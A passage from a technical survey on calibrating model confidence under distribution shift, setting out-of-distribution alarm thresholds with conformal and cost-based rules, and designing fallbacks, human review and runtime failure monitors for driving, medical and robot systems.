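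They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation scenes and tested them on the other 60%, then on versions of the data with ten kinds of corruption at three strengths. In a third test, they trained and calibrated the camera model in Boston and tested it in Singapore. The table gives the average difference, in per cent, between confidence and the share of boxes that matched a real object to within two metres, using a separate isotonic regression for each class.

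| Model and test data | Uncalibrated | Isotonic regression | With density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary scenes | 8.56 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.04 | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.11 | 5.14 | 3.65 |
| Lidar, ordinary scenes | 15.51 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.49 | 7.08 | 6.90 |

Ordinary calibration by class accounts for most of the improvement. Using density improves the result by about 0.2 points more under corruption and 1.5 points more in Singapore. The Singapore result is the strongest, but it covers only one pair of cities. When the researchers replaced the normalizing flow with a simpler mixture of Gaussians, the camera model's error under corruption was 7.43%, almost the same as without density. The flow took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries, compared with 0.6 for the mixture, which is a noticeable delay in a car that must react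 in real time.

For the boxes, they checked whether the stated ranges contained the true value as often as claimed. Under corruption, the average error for lidar box positions fell from 5.3 to 4.0 percentage points when each class had its own correction. With one correction shared by all classes, however, the error for camera box sizes rose from 6.1 to 6.9 points.

### When distance and error come apart

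A correction based on distance can make a model underconfident if the model works well on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the tester in the running example lowers the confidence on alarmed inputs from 0.85 to 0.70, which removes the gap between confidence and accuracy. A different shift then raises the alarm too, but leaves accuracy at 0.92. The uncorrected confidence of 0.85 would have been 7 points too low, and the corrected confidence is 22 points too low.

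The opposite failure occurs when the model is wrong on inputs that look familiar, such as the dogs with cat-like features in Li and colleagues' experiment. The distance is then small, so DAC leaves the confidence almost unchanged, and a better calibration formula cannot fix this.

The assumption failed in the simulated driving test of Postels and colleagues, where an AUROC of 0.467 means that the density score tended to be slightly higher on correctly labelled pixels than on wrong ones. A correction proportional to that score would have lowered confidence slightly more, on average, where the model was right. DAC could not have learned the opposite correction, because its weights cannot be negative. At best it would have set them to zero, and only if the ordinary held-out data had shown no useful relation between distance and error. The limit in *Query2Uncertainty* keeps a mistaken correction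 small, but it also restricts the correction on inputs where confidence should fall a lot.

Because both methods fit their corrections to ordinary data, the tester has to check them on labelled shifted data not used in the fitting. The gap by score group should shrink without turning strongly negative in the most unfamiliar groups, and the Brier score should be lower than with ordinary calibration alone. Estimating $\gamma$ separately for each kind of shift also helps. If it is negative for fog and positive for night scenes, for example, a correction that lowers confidence with distance will help in one and do harm in the other. In that case, the detector score is more useful reported separately from the confidence.

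## Setting the alarm threshold

A detector score produces alarms only after someone chooses a threshold. A low threshold catches more failures but flags more correct answers. To choose the threshold, engineers commonly fix the alarm rate on familiar inputs, maximise a summary such as F1 on a mixture of familiar and shifted inputs, cap the selective risk, or minimise expected cost. Fixing the alarm rate is easiest because it needs neither shifted data nor failure labels.

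### A fixed false-alarm rate

A false alarm here means an alarm on an ID input, even if the model got that input wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* observes that detector papers usually give only vague advice, such as accepting a high proportion of ID inputs. The split-conformal method turns this advice into a guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the procedure, which works with any detector:

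1. Fit the detector on training data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Compute its scores on $N$ further ID inputs, the calibration set, which played no part in the fitting.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score in place $\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$ as the threshold, and raise an alarm on any new input that scores higher.

With 999 calibration scores and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. If a new ID input comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it lands in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Ties can only lower that chance. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the same formula in a safety system for robots.

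An equivalent version gives each input a p-value,

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{N+1},$$

and raises an alarm when $p(x) \le \alpha$. Here $s(x)$ is the new input's score and the $s_i$ are the calibration scores. The p-value can never fall below $1/(N+1)$, so a calibration set of 99 inputs cannot give alarms at a false-alarm rate below 1%.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new input would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but measurements taken in sequence often are not, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, because each depends on earlier ones.

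The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the tester might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) calls such guarantees weak for this reason. For one particular calibration set, the true false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, give its distribution as

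$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; N+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor \alpha (N+1) \rfloor.$$

They checked the formula on a large collection of house-number images, divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. The 53 false-alarm rates varied around the target almost exactly as the formula predicts. For a 5% target and calibration sets of 999 inputs, the formula predicts a true rate between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of sets. With 99 inputs, the range is roughly 2% to 10%.

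A tester who needs more certainty that the true false-alarm rate stays within the limit can use a stricter cut-off on the p-value. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cut-off that meets the limit with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration inputs, a cut-off of 4.1% keeps the true rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability. This moves the threshold from the 950th score to the 959th. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives a bound that holds at every threshold at once, so the tester can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

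### What the false-alarm rate leaves open

Setting the false-alarm rate does not guarantee that the alarm catches errors. A detector that produced random numbers would have the same 5% false-alarm rate and would catch 5% of the failures. Real detectors catch more, but how many more depends on the shift. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, report that thresholds accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted between 32% and 91% of OOD images in the OpenOOD benchmark.

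Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate receives a million familiar inputs and a thousand unfamiliar ones, it raises about 50,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false to a chosen level $\alpha$. In a batch of $m$ inputs, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. For example, in a batch of 100 with a 20% limit, flagging ten inputs requires the tenth smallest p-value to be 0.02 or less. In their demonstration on space shuttle data with a 20% limit, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

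This procedure still counts unfamiliar inputs rather than model failures. In the running example, the perfect OOD detector raises no false alarms by this count, even though the model is right on 70% of the inputs the detector flags.

The same counting argument can limit the chance of missing a failure if the calibration set consists of labelled failures. With 99 of them, the tester can set the threshold just below the tenth-lowest score, so that a new failure from the same source has at most a 10% chance of raising no alarm. But if the detector ranks failures badly, the threshold may have to be so low that most correct answers raise an alarm too. The guarantee also holds only if future failures resemble the labelled ones, which is unlikely under a new kind of shift.

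### The cost rule

To decide how many alarms are worth having, the engineer has to compare the cost of a failure with the cost of a fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of using the model's answer. Suppose a failure costs $C_{\text{fail}}$, a fallback costs $C_{\text{fb}}$, and the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being a failure. Accepting the answer costs $p\,C_{\text{fail}}$ on average, so the system should fall back when

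$$p\,C_{\text{fail}} > C_{\text{fb}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{fb}}}{C_{\text{fail}}}.$$

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces this loss-based approach to Chow in 1970. The rule assigns the same loss to every use of the fallback, although a real fallback can also go wrong.

In the running example, a failure has a loss of 10 and a fallback has a loss of 1, so the break-even probability of failure is 10%. The model is wrong on 6% of the 9,000 inputs without an alarm and on 30% of the 1,000 with one.

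| Policy | Failures accepted | Fallbacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 840 | 0 | 8,400 |
| Fall back on alarms | 540 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| Always fall back | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Falling back on alarms is the cheapest of the three. If the model's accuracy on alarmed inputs were 93%, however, those inputs would contain only 70 errors, and the fallbacks would cost 1,000 but save only 700. The alarm would still be informative, since the error rate would be 7% with an alarm and 6% without, but acting on it would waste money. If a failure cost 20, the break-even probability would be 5%, so even the answers without an alarm would be too risky. Always falling back would then cost 10,000, compared with 11,800 for falling back only on alarms.

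With a continuous detector score, the threshold belongs at the score where the failure rate reaches the break-even point. The average failure rate above a threshold can be higher than break-even even when the rate just above the threshold is lower. Suppose a detector flags 1,400 inputs and the model gets 312 of them wrong. The average error rate is 22.3%, well above the break-even point of 10%. But if the 400 lowest-scoring of these inputs contain only 24 errors, a rate of 6%, using the fallback for them costs 400 and saves 240. Raising the threshold to exclude them would reduce the total cost. The tester can find the break-even score by estimating the failure rate in narrow bands of the score. Alternatively, the system can apply the cost rule to each answer's failure probability, estimated with the previous section's regression of correctness on confidence and detector score.

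When people can't agree on how bad a failure is, it may be easier to set a limit on selective risk. The tester then picks the highest coverage at which the failure rate among accepted answers stays within the limit. In the running example, a limit of 7% allows a coverage of about 94%, with ties broken at random. A limit of 5% can't be met, because the perfect OOD detector doesn't separate the familiar inputs the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

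The limit should also allow for chance. If 10 of 200 accepted test answers are failures, the observed risk is 5%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 8%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that just meets the limit also biases the estimated risk downward, so the tester should confirm the chosen threshold on new data.

### Base rates

The best threshold also depends on how often shifted inputs occur. Suppose a more realistic detector raises an alarm on 95% of shifted inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and that within each group it is equally likely to do so whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The model still gets 30% of shifted inputs and 6% of familiar ones wrong. The table gives the results for 10,000 inputs.

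| Share shifted | Alarms on shifted inputs | Alarms on familiar inputs | Error rate among alarmed inputs | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of falling back on alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 22.3% | 8,400 | 6,680 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 9.9% | 6,240 | 6,248 |

When 10% of inputs are shifted, the alarm saves 1,720. When 1% are shifted, most alarms come from familiar inputs, and the error rate among flagged inputs drops just below the 10% break-even point. The alarm then causes a small net loss, even though the detector, the model and the false-alarm rate are the same.

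A stricter threshold can make the alarm worthwhile again. Suppose it cuts the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 80%. If 1% of inputs are shifted, the error rate among alarmed inputs rises to 16.7%, and the total cost falls to about 6,120. If 10% are shifted, the total cost is about 6,840, which is higher than with the looser threshold. The engineer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common shifted inputs will be.

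### Tuning on known shifts

Some engineers tune the threshold on a mixture of familiar and shifted inputs and keep the value with the highest F1, which again combines the alarm's precision and recall on failures. F1 depends heavily on the mixture. If a share $e$ of the tuning inputs are failures, flagging everything gives an F1 of $2e/(1+e)$. This is 0.82 when 70% of the inputs are failures, a score that a real detector may not beat, but only 0.15 at the running example's 8.4%.

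*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested whether such tuning prepares an alarm for unforeseen shifts. The researchers combined three image datasets, two network architectures and four detectors (MSP, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) into 24 monitors. Each monitor had to flag the network's errors under nine threats, one at a time: three sets of new classes, three alterations (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks.

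They tuned each threshold in four ways: on familiar images alone, or on familiar images plus images of the threat used in the test, of the other eight threats, or of all nine. They then tested the threshold on separate images, some familiar and some of that threat.

Maximising F1 went wrong at once. In 116 of 864 runs, the chosen threshold flagged every test image. The researchers tried two remedies. One was to repeat the rarer kind of tuning example until errors and correct answers were roughly balanced. The other was to replace F1 with the g-mean,

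$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

where specificity is the share of correct answers that raise no alarm. Flagging everything gives a specificity of zero, and therefore a g-mean of zero. Balanced F1 produced thresholds that caught more errors, and the g-mean produced thresholds that rejected fewer correct answers.

Tuning on familiar images plus the threat to come worked better than the other three approaches. Adding only other threats did not reliably help. It was better than using familiar images alone with balanced F1, but worse with the g-mean. When the researchers compared the better version of each, familiar images alone scored higher on the g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1. When the right threat was already included, adding the other eight made tuning worse because they diluted its influence on the threshold. The researchers suggest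 that mixing so many threats spreads out the scores of both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the mix suits no single threat.

They therefore recommend setting the threshold with familiar images and the g-mean when an engineer cannot predict the shift. This also gave a better balance than the usual practice of accepting 95% of correct answers, though it rejected more correct answers. The comparison ranks the approaches over 216 cases, so it shows which tends to be better but not by how much. The g-mean does not account for costs or base rates. It suits a tester who knows neither, but the cost rule is better for one who has estimates of both.

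Shifts can differ so much that no threshold would suit them all. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes detectors to a stated goal, such as catching as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ID images. The paper compares the tool's detectors on handwritten digits. The gradient-based detector GradNorm was the best at detecting added noise, with an OOD AUROC of 0.89. On images with inverted colours its AUROC was 0, rounded to two decimals, so it scored nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than nearly every original. A threshold tuned on noise would catch almost none of the inverted digits.

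*From Misclassifications to Outliers* measured how thresholds tuned on one kind of OOD data perform on another. The paper tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier's alarm with CIFAR-10 photographs as the OOD data, then applied the same thresholds to a test with handwritten digits from MNIST. It tested alarms based on confidence alone, the ReAct score alone, and both together with separate thresholds. F1 here follows the paper's definition, which counts accepted correct answers as the successes.

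| Score | Tuned and measured with CIFAR-10 | Same thresholds on MNIST | Best thresholds on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 31.5 | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 31.7 | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 33.2 | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still performed better than either score alone after the move to MNIST. But unsuitable thresholds lowered its performance by 5.9 points, far more than its 1.1-point advantage over ReAct. The tuned rule required a confidence of at least 0.927, while the best rule for MNIST required only 0.371. ReAct probably detected most of the digits as OOD, so a strict confidence limit mainly rejected correct answers. This result comes from only one pair of OOD datasets, but it shows how far DS-F1 can overstate the performance an engineer can expect on a new shift.

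### The optimal rule with new classes

If the probabilities were known, the cost rule would also determine how to combine confidence with unfamiliarity. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) and *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derive this combination for inputs from new classes, where every prediction is wrong.

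Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $r(x)$ the probability that the model is wrong on $x$ if $x$ is ID, and $g(x) = p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ the density ratio, which measures how much more often such an input occurs among OOD data than among ID data. Accepting the answer has an expected cost proportional to

$$C_{\text{fail}}\,\bigl[(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,r(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\bigr],$$

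and falling back has one proportional to

$$C_{\text{fb}}\,\bigl[(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{OOD}}(x)\bigr].$$

Writing $c = C_{\text{fb}}/C_{\text{fail}}$ and dividing both by $C_{\text{fail}}(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ gives the rule: fall back when

$$r(x) + (1-c)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c.$$

The best score is therefore a weighted sum of the risk of an ordinary error and the density ratio. The weight on the density ratio grows with the base rate of OOD inputs. Without OOD inputs, the second term vanishes and Chow's rule remains. For example, if $c = 0.1$ and an input has a 5% risk of an ordinary error, the system should fall back once the density ratio exceeds 0.5 when 10% of inputs are OOD, or 5.5 when 1% are. Franc and colleagues also allow a separate cost for each kind of mistake, and show that a weighted sum remains optimal when the engineer sets limits on the two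 acceptance rates instead of assigning costs.

They illustrate the rule with artificial data for which they know all the probabilities. The system had to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Using the density ratio alone, it got 15.7% of the accepted ID inputs wrong. The best weighted sum lowered this to 13.3%. Using the error risk alone, the system could not meet both limits. The density ratio and the weighted sum both had an OOD AUROC of 0.88, so a benchmark based on that measure would not have shown the difference between them.

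Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a fixed confidence threshold can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, and a blurred picture looks equally like either. Softmax divides all the probability between cat and dog, so the classifier's confidence is 0.5 whether the chance that the animal is a fox is 2% or 90%, and no confidence threshold can separate the two cases.

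In practice, nobody knows the density ratio. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that no method can reliably learn the optimal rule from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions. This is because two settings can have identical ID data but different OOD data, and the best rule in one can be poor in the other. The split-conformal guarantee avoids this problem only because it does not cover OOD inputs.

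Both groups suggest recording unlabelled inputs in deployment, which mix ID and OOD data, and training a second classifier to distinguish this mixture from known ID data. The density ratio can then be estimated from the second classifier's output. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-100 classifier, using the area under a risk-coverage curve that also counts accepted OOD images (lower is better). The area was 0.199 with this method and 0.287 with confidence alone when the OOD data in both the recorded mixture and the test were photographs of places.

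The method did less well when the OOD data in the mixture differed from the OOD data in the test. With random internet images in the mixture and house numbers in the test, its area was 0.289. A weighted sum of confidence and a ready-made feature score, which needed no OOD data, did better, at 0.204. But on textures the same sum was worse than confidence alone, at 0.461 against 0.350.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* later tested two versions of the weighted sum and found smaller benefits. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD data, the better version lowered AURC from 0.368 to 0.357, but on ImageNet both versions did slightly worse than confidence alone. The theory gives the right form for the score, but a poor estimate of the density ratio can remove its advantage.

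### Thresholds that adapt during use

Yamada and colleagues update the threshold as labels arrive. In their system, ASAT, a person checks every input that raises an alarm and a random 20% of the others, and records whether each is OOD. Each OOD input found in the random sample counts five times, because it represents about five that the system accepted. ASAT uses these counts to estimate the share of OOD inputs it would accept at each possible threshold. It then uses the loosest threshold that keeps this share, plus a margin for uncertainty, below 5%. It also periodically retrains the detector score on the OOD inputs it has found.

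At first ASAT has too few OOD examples, so it sends every input to a person. In tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and one input in five from new classes, it kept the share of accepted OOD inputs below 5% after this stage. Starting from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more ID inputs than a system that updated only the threshold.

When Yamada and colleagues suddenly replaced easily recognised OOD images with ones closer to CIFAR-10, the share of accepted OOD images rose above the 5% limit until the system adapted. The share stayed within the limit when they made the opposite change. Using only recent labels helped the system adapt faster but widened the margin for uncertainty, so more ID inputs went to a person.

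Their proof that the limit holds assumes that the OOD data do not change. It also covers a more cautious version than the one in the experiments, where they set the margin partly by tuning. They tested only inputs from new classes. For inputs such as night-time photographs, which the model may still classify correctly, the person would have to record whether the answer was a failure. The same weighting would then give an estimate of the share of failures that the system accepts.

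## Choosing what the system does after an alarm

A threshold determines when the alarm goes off. What the system should do next depends on how often the model is wrong on inputs that trigger the alarm and on whether its confidence already reflects those errors.

| Test result on alarmed inputs | Response |
|---|---|
| The model is overconfident, but its most confident answers are still reliable | Correct the confidence, or require more of it |
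| The model is often wrong at every level of confidence | Reject the answer and use the fallback |
| The model is about as accurate as its confidence implies | Log the alarm and decide on confidence alone |

Inputs from new classes always belong in the middle row. The last row covers alarms that are unrelated to errors and alarms that add no information beyond the confidence, like those from the second detector in the running example. Logging these alarms is still useful because a sudden rise in them can show that the inputs have changed.

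### Requiring more confidence

In the running example, the model's confidence on alarmed inputs is 15 points too high on average. If the gap is the same at every level of confidence, an answer with a stated confidence of $c$ is right with probability $c - 0.15$. To give every accepted answer at least an 80% chance of being right, the system must require a confidence of at least 0.95 on alarmed inputs and 0.81 on other inputs, where the gap is one point. For a 90% chance, the threshold on alarmed inputs would be 1.05, which no answer can reach, so all alarmed inputs go to the fallback. The break-even failure rate of 10% in the previous section is equivalent to this 90% requirement.

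The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant gap. The same averages also fit a model whose odds of being right on alarmed inputs are 0.41 times the odds implied by its confidence. A confidence of 0.95 would then mean an accuracy of 89%, and 0.956 would be enough for 90%. The two assumptions give the same accuracy at a confidence of 0.85, the group's average, but not at 0.95, where the system has to decide. The tester should therefore measure accuracy directly among the alarmed answers that meet the proposed confidence limit. This can take a lot of data. If 50 alarmed answers meet the limit and 40 are right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about 69% to 91%.

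An engineer who has already used the detector score to correct the confidence should keep the ordinary limit, because raising it as well would correct for the same overconfidence twice.

### Testing the fallback on alarmed inputs

The fallback's own mistakes also count. Suppose human reviewers are right on 75% of the alarmed inputs and the model is right on 70%. Sending all 1,000 to review then prevents a net 50 errors. But if each review carries a loss of 1 and each error a loss of 10, review is the worse choice even though reviewers are more accurate. Its expected loss per input is 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5, compared with 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 for accepting the model's answer.

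In general, if $e_m$ and $e_f$ are the error rates of the model and the fallback on alarmed inputs, the fallback is worth using when

$$e_m - e_f > \frac{C_{\text{use}}}{C_{\text{fail}}},$$

where $C_{\text{use}}$ is the cost of using it and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the cost of an error. Here the reviewers would have to be more than 10 points better than the model, and they are 5 points better. This also changes the confidence requirement. With review at 3.5 per case, the model's answer is the cheaper choice whenever its chance of being wrong is below 35%. Under the constant gap, the required confidence on alarmed inputs falls from an impossible 1.05 to 0.80, provided that reviewers do equally well at every level of model confidence.

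Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to their accuracy on flagged ones, because whatever makes an input hard for the model may make it hard for people too. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), a model judging statements about non-disclosure agreements got 237 of 2,091 wrong. On a sample of cases like these, experts reached an F1 score of 34.2%. The paper suggests that some of the reference labels may have been faulty, so the experts probably did better than that. Even so, it estimates that sending exactly the 237 errors to experts would raise the overall score from 88.7% to 92.6% and take 14 hours of review, compared with 123 for the whole set.

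That estimate depends on a perfect error detector, which sends experts only the cases the model got wrong, so any correct answer they give is a gain. If the same experts replaced the model on inputs where it was right 70% of the time, they would add far more errors than they removed.

An alarm can also change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and an AI predicted each condition separately. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld predictions the researchers knew were wrong, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect detector, and displayed a message that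 the model was deferring to the clinician.

On the conditions that the AI mostly got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did when no AI was involved. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. All of them did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may explain some of the difference. The result still undermines the common assumption that reviewers will decide the same way after an alarm as they did in the past without AI. The tester should measure reviewers' decisions when they see the alarm, and count missed cases separately from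 needless treatments.

Medical studies of uncertain cases have had mixed results. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* examines a system that reads eye scans to judge whether a retinal disease is active. The researchers tried a "safety zone" of middling scores, for which the system makes no recommendation and a person reviews the scan. The zone held 89 of the 412 examinations but 36 of the 61 errors, so the AI was wrong on 40% of the scans in it and 8% of the rest. Reviewers wouldn't need to be especially accurate to make fewer errors than the AI on the scans in the zone.

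In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, however, the AI did well on the ambiguous cases that seemed to need a person. Its AUROC for deciding which women to recall was 88.1% on these cases and 85.9% overall, compared with 83.0% for unaided radiologists on all cases. Combining the radiologists' judgements with the AI's gave 88.4% overall, the best of the arrangements tested. When a case is uncertain, it may therefore be better to add a second opinion to the model's answer than to replace that answer.

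Some systems learn when to hand a case to an expert by training on examples of both model and expert answers. The learned rule may fail when inputs no longer resemble the training data, which is when an alarm matters most. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared learned rules with ordinary uncertainty scores on eye images from inside and outside the training distribution, and concluded that uncertainty scores are a promising choice. Experts' performance can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, 2026) points to systematic shifts in fields such as radiology and aviation, and feeds the experts' recent record into the rule that decides who answers. A fallback that passes its test may therefore need to be tested again within months.

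### Keeping a safe plan within reach

A moving robot often cannot wait for a reviewer, and its fallback may be dangerous when it is needed. For example, a drone that lands whenever its vision fails may come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available and a monitor that triggers it.

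MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues add a recovery set, which is a set of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely without its vision network. For the drone, this could be any landed position away from the road. At each time step the controller does the following:

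1. It estimates the robot's position from the camera and assumes that the error is within a chosen bound.
2. It makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan uses only trusted sensors and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the disturbances and estimation errors within their bounds.
3. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
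4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the fallback plan. Otherwise the controller plans again.

The shared first action keeps the fallback plan usable because, when the alarm comes, the robot has already taken that plan's first step and can continue without relying on the latest camera estimate. A wider error bound makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, but a narrower one makes it switch to the fallback more often.

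The safety proof needs an alarm no later than the first moment when the estimation error exceeds the bound. Successive frames in one run are too closely related for ordinary split-conformal calibration, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate on whole runs. From each run with an excessive error, they keep only the detector score at the first such moment. The runs are independent of one another, so these scores can serve as a calibration set of failures. The chance of missing a fault in a new run is then at most

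$$\delta + \frac{1}{N_f+1} + \text{TV},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen risk, $N_f$ is the number of calibration runs with a fault, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far first faults in use differ from those in calibration. To hold the first two terms to 5%, the engineer needs at least 20 runs with faults. With fewer, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at every step.

The guarantee holds only if a safe plan exists at the start, the trusted sensors stay accurate, disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, and the engineer knows a recovery set and how to remain in it. The TV term disappears only if the mix of environments stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, with a supervisor that knows the true state and triggers the fallback at the first fault. A poor detector causes more false alarms but does not weaken the bound on misses.

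Sinha and colleagues tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The tests added bad weather, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly. After 100 calibration runs, the researchers ran 900 tests. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a risk tolerance of 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

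Without the fallback, more than 80% of the runs that ended in a stop would have ended off the runway. The other stops were not needed to prevent this, although almost all of them followed a real error in the network's estimate. So the monitor predicts perception errors very well and accidents somewhat less well. Sinha and colleagues recommend future work on this difference.

They also ran simpler drone simulations with a perfect monitor, to test the planning alone. A drone whose controller had no fallback plan crashed when its vision failed. Another, whose controller looked for a fallback only after the failure, had to land in the forbidden area.

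The same approach is harder to use when engineers cannot write down a safe set in advance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes FORTRESS, which uses foundation models (large general-purpose networks) to devise fallback plans during operation and counts a plan as safe if it stays away from known failure states. Testers cannot test such a plan beforehand, so they have to evaluate the planner over many simulated alarms.

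### Monitors for robot policies

Much recent work on alarms concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to assign a failure score to every moment of a run. Its training data included successful and failed runs, but no record of when each failure began.

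A score that is normal while the arm grasps an object may be suspicious when the arm has barely started. Park and colleagues therefore let the threshold change during the run. One group of successful runs gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each time step $t$ and the usual spread around it, $\sigma_t$. For each run in a second group, they find the largest value that $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ reaches. If $h$ is the level that all but a share $\alpha$ of those runs stay below, the threshold is

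$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + h\,\sigma_t.$$

Like Sinha and colleagues, they take one number from each whole run, but they use successful runs instead of failed ones. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that calibrating on successful runs also cannot rule out false alarms when the robot succeeds in unfamiliar conditions.

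On tasks the monitor had not been trained on, the time-varying threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 89.2% for one of the robot policies, π0, compared with 70.3% for a constant threshold calibrated on the same kind of data. For another policy, OpenVLA, the two thresholds gave almost equal balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not, so guessing gives 50%.

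The next table compares the balanced accuracy, in per cent, of the monitor and two OOD detectors, which Park and colleagues extended to use the failed runs as well. Each benchmark had seven seen tasks and three unseen ones.

| Policy and benchmark | Park et al., seen | Park et al., unseen | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | Nearest neighbours, seen | Nearest neighbours, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
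| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 51.3 | 75.8 | 63.9 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 63.4 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 85.6 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 |

On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing. A new task looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is succeeding at it, which may explain much of the drop in performance. The learned score still performed well on LIBERO-10 but lost 14 points on VLABench, where nearest neighbours did almost as well. The false-alarm guarantee is also only approximate for unseen tasks, because their thresholds come from successful runs on seen tasks.

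*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) handles harmless novelty differently. Its monitor, FIPER, computes an unfamiliarity score and a measure of how uncertain the robot's next actions are. It predicts a failure only when both exceed their own time-varying thresholds.

Besides stopping the robot, a failure score can help choose its movements. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several movements at each decision, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest failure score. The success rate rose from 83.4% to 87.4%, without any fallback controller or extra training of the policy.

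### Whether acting on the alarm helps

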